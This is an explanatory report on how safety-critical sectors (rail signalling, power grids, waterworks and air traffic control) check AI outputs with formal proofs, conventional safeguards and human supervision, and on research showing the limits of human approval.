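Testing covers a sample of cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every case that the model of the design includes. For an interlocking, the property might be that no sequence of requests can set two conflicting routes at once.

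In the B method, which industry has used for over 25 years, engineers write a specification in set theory and logic. They turn it into code in small steps and prove at each step that the result still meets the specification. The method suits a small checker with written rules. Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks, but Gruteser and colleagues point out that these techniques are hard to scale to large networks. Proving the checker correct is therefore more practical than proving the same of the AI it checks.

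Software that has been proven to meet its specification can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. If the specification of CLEARSY's checker treats two visible rails as clear track, a proven checker will not protect a person lying between them. Proven software can also receive wrong data. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS Level 2 took a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. French investigators recommended using formal proof tools when assessing checks on ETCS data.

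### Language models in signalling design

Language models can speed up design work. On one project, Gabler and Hiremath used AI and scripts to collect the assumptions scattered through thousands of pages of design documents. This took a few hours, whereas an intern would have needed two or three weeks. They liken such a tool to "a highly productive but slightly dim intern" whose work always needs checking. The engineers still did all their usual reviews, so the project was no worse off than before if the AI missed something.

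Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a more ambitious use at CLEARSY. ETCS depends on large amounts of data about each line, such as the positions of balises, speed limits and gradients. The team writes rules for these data in the mathematical language of the B method, and a program called a solver looks for anything that breaks them. One rule concerns balises that belong to the same group and lie on the same stretch of track:

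if position(x) < position(y), then position(y) − position(x) ≥ 5 m

The solver tests every such pair in about seven seconds and lists any that are too close together. A similar rule requiring every route to include all the axle counter sections along it could also have caught the British design error reported in 2009.

Anthropic's language model Claude drafted the rules and much of the software that prepares the data. The solver, not Claude, determines whether the data are correct, and engineers review what Claude has written.

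| Part of the system | State in mid-2026 | What an engineer must review |
|---|---|---|
| Rules drafted by the language model | 82 rules, of which 22 come from the ETCS specifications | Whether each rule means the same as the clause behind it |
| Conversion of track data for the solver | Works on three demonstration databases, but has no certification | Whether the converted data match the original |
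| Checks by the solver | 42 rules run on a layout with planted errors, and three on a more realistic one | Whether a reported violation is a fault in the data or in the rule |
| Test scenarios drafted by the language model | In use during development | Whether the scenario loads and behaves sensibly in the simulator |
| Assistant that answers engineers' questions and proposes changes to data | Blueprint | Every change, before anyone saves it |

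The blueprint would let a signalling engineer ask in ordinary language which balises were too close together, or how to correct a gradient. The language model would propose a change and run the solver on the rules affected by that change. The engineer would then accept or reject the change, and a log would record each proposal with the solver's result.

On the layout with planted errors, 28 rules found no violation, seven found planted violations, and seven did not apply to anything in the layout. Lecomte and Germain do not give the total number of planted errors, so the number the rules missed is unknown. The more realistic layout had only three signals and six balises, and all three rules checked on it passed.

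As evidence that the safeguards work, they also report that the simulator refused to load a scenario that the language model had written. The file looked valid but was missing its MD5 fingerprints, which are codes calculated from its contents, so the refusal is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch a dangerous speed limit. Their other examples are more relevant. The language model confused positions along one stretch of track with positions on the whole layout, and wrote overly broad rules about balise distances. The solver or a reviewer caught these mistakes.

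Reviewing the rules matters most, because the solver applies them without checking whether they are correct. If the language model wrote 0.5 metres instead of 5, the solver would approve balises one metre apart. Missing rules matter just as much, because the solver cannot detect an error that no rule covers. The team found 147 rules in the ETCS specifications, but could check only 43 of them with this kind of track data, and had written 22. Checking the other 104 would mostly require decoding the messages that balises send, simulating the equipment on the train, or knowing the operating procedures.

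CLEARSY already requires someone other than the designer to review rules and data, and has extended this requirement to the language model's work. It has not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took, which will largely determine whether the method saves time. The team used only demonstration data. Customers' confidential data would need a model running on private computers, and such a model may be weaker and leave the reviewers with more mistakes to find.

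### Whether existing standards are enough

Supporters of the checker approach think existing standards can cover many uses of AI. If a conventional component performs the whole safety function, assessors can apply the usual standards to that component and need not certify the model. Henon believes this could work even at the highest safety levels. Gabler and Hiremath recommend surrounding AI with deterministic controls, so that a railway can treat the AI as having no safety function.

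Other engineers want to use AI where no such checker exists. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the European rail standards alone cannot certify their obstacle detector, however good its figures are. EN 50129 accepts duplicate channels as protection against random hardware faults, but not against mistakes that a model has learned. Gleirscher and colleagues would use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that takes such mistakes into account. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also call for dedicated safety specifications for AI. The French rail safety authority, EPSF (2024), says that machine-learning models raise new issues for demonstrating safety.

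New standards would also help engineers agree on how to calculate AI failure rates. Gabler and Hiremath propose that AI reading trackside marker boards should have at most a 0.001% chance of missing a board in any third of a second. They convert this to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which would satisfy SIL 4. But they divided by the 10,800 thirds of a second in an hour when they should have multiplied. If a board were always in view, the correct figure would be about 0.1 failures per hour, more than 100 million times higher.

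The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different functions. Existing standards are a reasonable basis for AI that requests routes through an interlocking or drafts data for a solver to check. They are not enough for a detector that must recognise any obstacle on an open line, because no conventional component can do that job instead.

### Railway AI standards in 2026

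European standards bodies have so far clarified the existing rules more than they have added to them. EN 50716 marks AI as "Not Recommended" in safety-graded software, according to Gabler and Hiremath. The draft amendment keeps the standard's recommendations and adds no technical requirements, but it clarifies that the table with this advice does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of data and source code. That leaves more room for language models in design work, although the standard's rules for support tools still apply. For cloud tools that change over time, CENELEC wants engineers to record the versions of the models and data so that they can reproduce results. Comments on the draft closed on 26 June 2026, and publication is due in April 2027.

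International work is broader but does not focus on railways. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a design tool. ISO/IEC's TS 22440 series will cover the same three uses in more detail. Its third part, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

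There is less work specific to railways. DIN's *Terminology*, a German document, defines terms for railway AI but excludes safety. BSI's *GEL/9/-/6* lists only a cybersecurity project in progress for the British committee on railway AI and cybersecurity standards.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced special measures to have the standards needed for the EU's AI Act ready by the last quarter of 2026. One of these standards, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out how companies that provide AI systems should manage quality. It applies to every sector and does not specify how reliably a train must detect a person on the track.

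## Power grids, water supply and air traffic control

A bad traffic plan on a railway usually causes only delay, because trains can stop and the interlocking blocks conflicting routes. Power, water and air traffic control companies are using or testing AI for similar work, but a waterworks can stop only until its tanks run low, an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and stopping a power grid causes a blackout.

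### Why doing nothing can be unsafe on a power grid

Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one component, such as a line, transformer or generator. The remaining components must be able to carry the power without exceeding their limits. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, where N is the total number of components. Operators need the rule because lightning can disconnect a line in a fraction of a second, before anyone can respond.

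Suppose two parallel lines are a city's only supply. Each has a rating of 100 MW and carries 70 MW, so neither seems to be in trouble. If one fails, its power moves to the other almost instantly:

70 MW + 70 MW = 140 MW, on a line rated at 100 MW

The remaining line heats up, expands and sags. Protective equipment disconnects it before the heat does serious damage, and the city loses its whole supply. On a larger grid, the power would move to other lines and could overload them too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) points out that such a cascade can end in a large-scale blackout. This happened in North America in 2003.

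To comply with the rule, the operator has to reduce the total to 100 MW while both lines are still working. One way is redispatch, in which a power station inside the city generates 40 MW more and one outside it generates 40 MW less. Unlike a signaller, whose inaction leaves a train waiting at a red signal, a grid operator who does nothing here leaves the city in a state where a single lightning strike could cause a blackout, even though both lines are within their limits.

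The operator can wait for a failure only if there is enough time to act afterwards. Mussi and colleagues calculate the latest time to decide by subtracting the time an action takes from the deadline. If the remaining line can carry 140 MW for 15 minutes and the city's power station needs 10 minutes to increase its output, the operator has five minutes to decide. If the line can carry that load for only eight minutes, the power station has to increase its output before anything fails.

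Following the rule costs money even when nothing fails. Suppose redispatch costs €50 per MWh, or €2,000 an hour for 40 MW, and that one of the two lines fails every ten years, cutting 140 MW from the city for two hours at a cost of €10,000 per MWh. The blackout costs €2.8 million, but that averages only about €32 an hour over ten years. A model trained to minimise average cost on these figures would learn to ignore the rule. The figures exclude a cascade across the rest of the grid, which is rare, extremely expensive and hard to estimate. It is therefore safer to give the AI the rule as a fixed limit than to let it weigh the rule against other costs.

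### AI that recommends switching actions

Operators can often avoid redispatch, at very little cost, by changing which lines are connected. Power divides between two paths in inverse proportion to their reactance, roughly how strongly each path opposes alternating current. If 150 MW is split between a short path with a reactance of 2 units and a long one with 4, the short path carries 100 MW and the long one 50 MW.

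Suppose one line on the short path can carry only 90 MW. Farther along that path, two healthy lines run side by side. Disconnecting one of them might raise the path's reactance to 3. The flows would then change to about 86 MW on the short path and 64 MW on the other, which would relieve the overloaded line. But the grid would also have one line fewer in reserve, so the operator would have to check again that it meets the N−1 rule.

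On a grid with 1,000 lines, testing one switching action against the loss of each other line takes about 1,000 simulations. Testing every action individually takes about a million, and testing every pair takes about 500 million. Mussi and colleagues report that engineers explore solutions by hand and check them in simulations, with little access to automated assistants.

Machine learning can narrow the search for transmission lines to switch. In *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model called GridSFM to rank the lines. A conventional simulation can then check the most promising options. However, the simulation can approve a harmful action if its record of which switches are open is wrong, just as a railway planning tool can send trains over a closed track.

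Other researchers test software that controls a simulated grid step by step, as others do for trains in Flatland. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) covers both switching and generation, using a benchmark from AI4REALNET, the EU project that also works on railways. In 2022 the Austrian company enliteAI reported that its switching agent reduced average redispatch by 60% in simulation. That would be a large saving on a real grid, but an average shows little about how the agent would perform in the rare hour when one bad action could start a cascade of failures.

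GridOptions, a tool for power grid control rooms, recommends ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours. It works only under full human control, so an operator must act on its recommendations for them to take effect. *A Conceptual Framework* suggests letting operators enter their own solutions and compare them with the tool's, which could help them keep learning. A proposed assistant for real-time congestion would also learn from operators' feedback.

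Requiring a grid operator to approve the AI's recommendations works well for congestion expected the next day, because an operator who distrusts the advice has hours to look for a better option. It is less safe when the operator has only five minutes to act, because a recommendation that nobody reads has the same result as a wrong one. Letting the AI act without approval would remove that delay, but a bad switching action could disconnect the only line still working.

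It may work better if operators approve a response to each likely failure in advance and automatic equipment carries it out if the failure happens. Many grids already have schemes like this that work without AI. AI could help prepare more of them, and people would still have time to check each one.

Protective relays disconnect overloaded or faulty lines without waiting for an operator, and other automatic equipment cuts off some customers if generation falls too far below demand. These devices don't depend on the AI, but they do a different job from an interlocking. A relay protects its own line, and disconnecting that line may push more power onto the others.

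### Chemical dosing at a waterworks

Water quality usually changes more slowly than the flow on a power line, and a waterworks has a temporary safe state in which it stops sending out water and customers use what is in storage. A works that supplies 1,000 cubic metres an hour and has 12,000 in storage could stop for at most 12 hours. In practice it would have to restart sooner, because firefighters need a reserve and low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes.

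AI already controls treatment at some water plants. South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses it to set chemical doses at its plant in Hwaseong. The following example shows how a plant can limit the harm from a wrong dose of chlorine, which kills microbes. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hwaseong, but the safeguards are ordinary.

1. The AI uses the flow and the quality of the incoming water to choose a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre.
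2. A conventional controller accepts only doses between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre, and allows only gradual changes.
3. A pump adds chlorine in proportion to the measured flow. At 1,000 cubic metres an hour, this dose requires 1.5 kg an hour.
4. The water spends 30 minutes in a tank while the chlorine works. An analyser at the outlet measures how much is left.
5. If the reading is too high or too low, an alarm alerts the operator. If it is far outside the limits, a separate circuit closes the outlet.
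6. Laboratory staff test samples for chlorine and bacteria.

If the AI misplaces the decimal point and chooses 15 milligrams, the controller limits the dose to 2. A less obvious mistake can get through. After a storm, the river may carry so much dirt that the water needs 1.9 milligrams, while a model trained mostly on calm weather chooses 1.1. That dose is within the fixed limits, so the works depends on the analyser to detect that too little chlorine remains.

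A faulty sensor can cause a dosing error that neither the AI nor the controller prevents. If the flow meter reads 2,000 cubic metres an hour when the true figure is 1,000, the pump adds twice as much chlorine as it should, and the water gets 3 milligrams instead of the 1.5 that the AI chose and the controller accepted. The analyser can catch this error because it measures the water itself and does not use the flow meter.

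Switching off the chlorine pump would not be a safe response to every fault. Untreated water would continue to flow to customers, so the outlet has to close as well. Laboratory tests are too slow to block a bad batch, because growing bacteria from a sample takes about a day, and this works would send out 24,000 cubic metres in that time. The tests are still useful for finding lasting problems, such as an analyser that has slowly become inaccurate.

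The same approach works for water pumps. An AI might fill a water tower at night, when electricity is cheap, and let the level fall during the day. A simple float switch can start the pumps if the level gets too low, whatever the AI has scheduled.

These safeguards work only if they stay separate from the AI. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, lists running small trained models inside local controllers as a possible use of AI in operational technology, including to maintain a known safe state. If a waterworks put such a model in the controller that enforces its dose limits, a single faulty model could both set the dose and check it against the limits.

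The guidance also warns that models may become less accurate when a process changes, and that false alarms may distract operators. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and to keep their manual skills. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### Keeping aircraft apart

An air traffic controller has less time than a waterworks operator and cannot stop the traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted a British training course for AI. In that course, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they start 40 nautical miles apart at the same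 height, they will break the 5-nautical-mile limit in about two minutes and 11 seconds, and could collide 19 seconds later.

Controllers therefore try to give instructions that will stay safe even if they cannot give any more. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 36,000, and another will cross its path at 34,000 in three minutes and 45 seconds. If the first aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be well above the second when they cross. But if it climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will be at 34,500 feet, just 500 feet above the second.

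The safer instruction is to climb to 33,000 feet and wait for permission to go higher. If the radio then fails, the aircraft levels off 1,000 feet below the other one. This instruction resembles a movement authority, but a train can wait at the end of its authority, while the aircraft keeps moving and will soon approach other traffic.

Two conventional systems provide a further check. Software on the ground alerts the controller when aircraft are about to come too close. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that communicates directly with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend, typically in the last half minute or so before a possible collision. Pilots must normally follow its instructions even if the controller has told them otherwise. It does not depend on the ground software, but cannot protect against an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

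### How AI agents did on a controller's exam

Air traffic control tools in use detect possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but leave the controller to work out what to do, according to Carvell and colleagues. They say no system in service automates these decisions. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. It uses hand-designed methods and was not yet in operation when they wrote.

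NATS, Britain's main air traffic company, is developing AI controllers with two research partners in Project Bluebird. Carvell and colleagues, who work on the project, tested two agents on exercises from the first course that NATS trainees take. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient flight paths by repeatedly adjusting its plans. Neither learned its behaviour from data. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched, and an assessor then graded the results.

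In January 2025, Hawk failed in all four areas: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. Falcon passed only in coordination. In August, after its developers had revised the rules, Hawk passed in every area except safety.

Neither agent had let aircraft get closer than the limits allowed, so a count of violations would have given both a perfect score. The assessor's summary for Hawk still listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, or about one problem for every 13 minutes of traffic. The aircraft stayed apart in those cases, but a slow climb or a late response from a pilot might have brought them too close.

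Such judgements could vary between instructors, so the team also had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs by agents and human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above chance but far from perfect, and was about the same for agents as for people. The tests left out radio conversation, which is a large part of the job, and 90 minutes is too short to reveal rare errors.

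Project Bluebird's next major step is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data but gives instructions only to simulated aircraft. Karp and Iannotta report that the researchers planned it for 2026, with data flowing only one way so that nothing could get back into the control room. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), published in January, still describes the trial as an aim.

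A shadow trial of an AI air traffic controller is safe for passengers, but the simulated traffic can diverge from the real traffic. If the AI turns an aircraft left and the human controller turns the real one right, the two no longer match, and the rest of the test depends on how realistic the simulator is. Obstacle detectors on trains do not have this problem, because a detector in shadow mode monitors the same track that the driver sees. The researchers consider advice to human controllers a more realistic use of AI in the medium term than an agent that works alone.

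### Planning the flow of flights

AI has advanced further in planning, where people have more time. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator and air traffic operator, introduced a system called SMART around Washington, D.C. It analyses about 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes.

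Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) describes three stages of human review. Specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a planning layer and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

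On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. By its count, SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Those 180 flights amount to fewer than four a day, and the FAA's figures do not show how controllers' workload changed.

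A month earlier, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation period. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training. Bad advice from SMART would probably cause delays in most cases, but if it sent too many flights through one area, controllers would have less time for each conflict.

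European organisations are working on similar tools. Supervisors there decide when to divide busy airspace between more controllers. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed AI that would predict when this is necessary and either recommend the change or make it. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, reports November demonstrations of tools that forecast delays and software that checks whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. Certification was still a major obstacle.

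### The European regulator's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it does without a person. The descriptions below come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The examples are hypothetical.

| Level | Relationship with people | Possible use in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting old traffic data |
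| 1 | Assists a person, including with decisions | Suggesting a turn that the controller accepts or rejects |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Sending routine instructions while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Controlling an area of airspace by itself |

A controller can stay in the loop at Level 1 but may only be on the loop at Level 2. Level 3 includes systems whose user is elsewhere or absent during the operation, as EASA (2026) explained when it published draft guidance on them in June.

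The levels come from a plan EASA published in 2023 and are not yet categories of legal approval. EASA's concept papers provide guidance on meeting them. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the draft guidance for Level 3 closed in August.

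EASA would require less evidence for an AI tool when its output is checked. The tool may not need its own approval if a person or another system fully and independently verifies that output. When people rely on the output without such a check, the approval should match the risk. This resembles the railway argument for safety checkers. EASA also says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that the person's role must be realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

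### Comparing the safe states

When a rail interlocking refuses a dangerous request, the train waits safely at a red signal. A waterworks comes closest to this when it closes its outlet, provided it has enough water in storage. On a power grid, the equipment that prevents damage can also spread a blackout. In air traffic control, a warning can prevent a collision, but both aircraft then need new instructions. Requiring human approval therefore gives much less protection on a grid or in air traffic control, where a late decision can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

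| Sector | Safe state | Time available | Human role | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Trains stopped, though long waits and tunnels add danger | Seconds to minutes for routes | Signaller or traffic controller accepts or rejects advice | Interlocking and ETCS, but neither detects obstacles |
| Power | None that keeps everyone supplied | Less than a second for faults, minutes for overloads, hours for forecast congestion | Operator chooses switching and redispatch | Relays and automatic disconnection of customers |
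| Water | Outlet closed, for as long as storage lasts | Minutes to hours | Operator sets limits and responds to alarms | Dose limits, separate analysers and automatic shut-off, with laboratory tests afterwards |
| Air traffic | None while aircraft are flying | Minutes or less for conflicts, hours for planning | Controller separates aircraft, and managers decide on changes to traffic flow | Conflict alerts on the ground and collision avoidance on board |

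## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

To stop a wrong decision, a supervisor must notice the error, understand it, have the time and authority to act, and have a working alternative. Railway staff usually have more time than grid operators and air traffic controllers, who may have to approve an AI's advice before they have had time to think about it.

Suppose a planning tool advises a signaller to send a freight train ahead of a late passenger train. The tool's data leave out a temporary speed limit, which will slow the freight train and hold up the passenger train behind it. A signaller who doesn't know about the speed limit will see nothing wrong. One who finds the advice odd but can't say why may assume that the tool has better information. Another may understand the problem but have only 20 seconds left to act, or need permission from a controller who isn't answering the telephone.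 A signaller who has not replanned traffic by hand for years may be unable to come up with a better plan. Any of them might accept the advice, which would then be logged as approved by a person.

If each of the four requirements holds for 90% of wrong advice, independently of the others, the signaller stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the errors. If one requirement holds for only 10% of wrong advice, the signaller stops at most 10% of the errors, even if the other three always hold.

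### The acceptance model

A simple formula shows how much protection approval gives:

probability of a harmful action = probability that the AI is wrong × probability that the person accepts its advice when it is wrong

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of an AI's suggestions would cause harm if followed. If the supervisor catches 90% of these, one suggestion in 10,000 leads to a harmful action, compared with one in 2,000 if the supervisor catches only 50%. A control centre that receives 20 suggestions an hour, day and night, gets about 175,000 a year. That would result in about 18 harmful actions a year at the 90% catch rate and 88 at the 50% rate.

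The chance that a supervisor misses an AI's error depends on how often the AI errs, because people tend to check a reliable system less. Making the AI ten times more reliable may therefore improve safety by much less than tenfold.

| AI is wrong | Errors caught | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
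| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 11,000 |

If the catch rate falls from 90% to 10% as the AI improves, nearly all of the benefit disappears.

The formula also leaves out the harm from rejecting good advice. A signaller who rejected everything would catch every error but make the tool useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

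### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A signaller who checks reliable advice will rarely find an error. If a careful check takes 90 seconds and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the signaller has to spend 25 hours checking, on average, to find one error. At one error in 10,000, it takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research that found operators check less as a system's failure rate drops, and that people who watch for a rare signal get worse at detecting it the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement).

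People miss rare targets even when they look at every case. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) describes this "prevalence effect" for weapons in bags, abnormalities in medical images and hazards on the road. When nearly every case is normal, people tend to judge doubtful cases as normal too.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. In one version, with 57 students, some saw long runs of images in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous. These students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although the researchers had told them the proportion in advance.

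When the researchers combined seven judgements of each image by majority vote, the group missed even more of the rare cells than a typical individual did, because most members made the same mistake. Requiring the traffic controller and the signaller to agree, as on busy German lines, is safer than a majority vote because either can stop bad advice. But if both expect the advice to be good, they may overlook the same errors.

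These students had little training, and an error in one case in ten is still a hundred times more common than one in 1,000. The experiment doesn't give a catch rate for signallers, but it is good evidence that a rate measured when errors are frequent will be too high for rare errors.

Rare errors also make it hard to notice that an AI is getting worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* points out that an aid may become less reliable without any alert, so its users have to infer the change from a few errors that are partly due to chance. If an AI that makes 160 suggestions a shift went from one error in 1,000 suggestions to two in 1,000, even a signaller who caught every error would see about one every three shifts instead of one every six.

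### What signallers do while software sets the routes

The best evidence from railways comes from British signallers who supervise automatic route setting. This system follows written rules, which makes it easier to predict than a trained model. But it doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to rely on experience to decide when to step in.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. In 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, they recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing, using "quiet time" for anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea.

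| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0–21% |

Signallers with almost identical traffic behaved very differently, so the person seemed to matter more than the workload. Even the longest absence from a workstation lasted just under three minutes, and the longest quiet spell at the desk lasted 4 minutes 35 seconds. These breaks came mostly when trains were running smoothly. But the controller at the junction described earlier had only one minute to decide, so even a short break could be too long if nothing alerted them.

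The signallers also filled in a questionnaire. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to feel certain it would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to, which sounds more like faith than understanding. Balfe and colleagues studied only 19 people and compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity. About three of those 57 comparisons would look significant by chance, and they found nine. They did not record whether the software was right each time, so it is unclear whether the signallers who rarely intervened were well informed or complacent.

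*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, describes a simulator experiment that the same team ran with six signallers from a large London signal box. Each signaller worked for half an hour at each of three levels of automation. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The simulator scored performance against the timetable, and the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

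| Level of automation | Average score | Workload before the closure | Workload after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller sets every route | 75% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Trains follow fixed routes unless the signaller changes them | 82% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Software sets routes from the timetable and resolves conflicts | 85% | 1.8 | 3.7 |

With the most automation, workload doubled when the platform closed, because signallers who had mostly been watching had to route trains themselves. It was still lower than the workload of manual signalling before the closure. Fixed routes gave most of the improvement in performance with much simpler software. The experiment is good evidence that automation helps signallers run trains on time, though six people is a very small sample. It did not test how many wrong decisions signallers caught.

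### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the most difficult. People also have to watch for failures, which they do badly over long periods, and take over when the automation fails, using skills they no longer practise every day. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than its staff, the staff may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

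If a signaller used to replan traffic after 50 disruptions a year and an AI now handles 45 of them, the signaller gets a tenth as much practice. The remaining five disruptions are probably the ones the AI could not handle.

Some later evidence supports Bainbridge. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. In the paper's own experiment, 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half, software highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and the student had to resolve it. For the others, the software resolved conflicts itself. In both groups, the software failed on six of 30 conflicts.

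Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. In that time, two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 16 nautical miles a minute would get more than three nautical miles closer. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. Software that fails one time in five keeps people more alert than software that almost never fails.

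*Level of automation effects on train driver vigilance* tested whether people noticed a signal failure that occurred either in the first ten minutes of driving or after an hour. Vigilance was worst with an autopilot, and only the autopilot group showed signs of declining over time. Drivers with in-cab signals and automatic speed protection did about as well as those who drove manually. The problem therefore seems to come from having nothing to do, rather than from automation in general.

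Balfe and colleagues' experiment is partial evidence against Bainbridge, since signallers with the most automation still had the lowest workload and best scores after the disruption. But these signallers already had at least five years' experience, so we can infer little from the results about someone who has worked with an AI from their first day.

Evidence of skill loss is weaker, because most experiments last a few hours and skills fade over months or years. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) predicts boredom, fatigue and loss of skill among Swedish drivers who move from driving to supervising, but this is based on a desk analysis, not on tests of drivers over time. In a Dutch simulation from the same work, workload rose for traffic and network controllers, so relieving the driver can create work for someone else.

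AI adds another difficulty to Bainbridge's list. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model instructed to look for one thing may fail to report an unexpected hazard, and that a person who trusts the model is then poorly placed to notice it. For instance, a camera system set to report trespassers might not report smoke.

### How people respond to wrong advice

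*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to hold the wrong train. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem, such as a cracked rail that the software ranked as low risk, because the system did not report it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports one of the largest recent experiments. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list beside the work stated whether each of its five answers was correct, so working out the right mark was easy. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. Each teacher was told, at random, that the original mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

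When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made the error an estimated 22% larger. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The label therefore mattered less than how much of a plain three-point error remained, whether teachers attributed it to a colleague or an AI. A signaller checking a traffic plan has no list that marks each part as right or wrong.

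Other studies found that people distrust AI more than they overtrust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. They made an identification, then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. One group switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice more often. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which are the main concern when an AI monitors a railway and reports nothing.

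The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A control screen where "accept" takes one click and "reject" requires a form and a telephone call would push signallers towards accepting.

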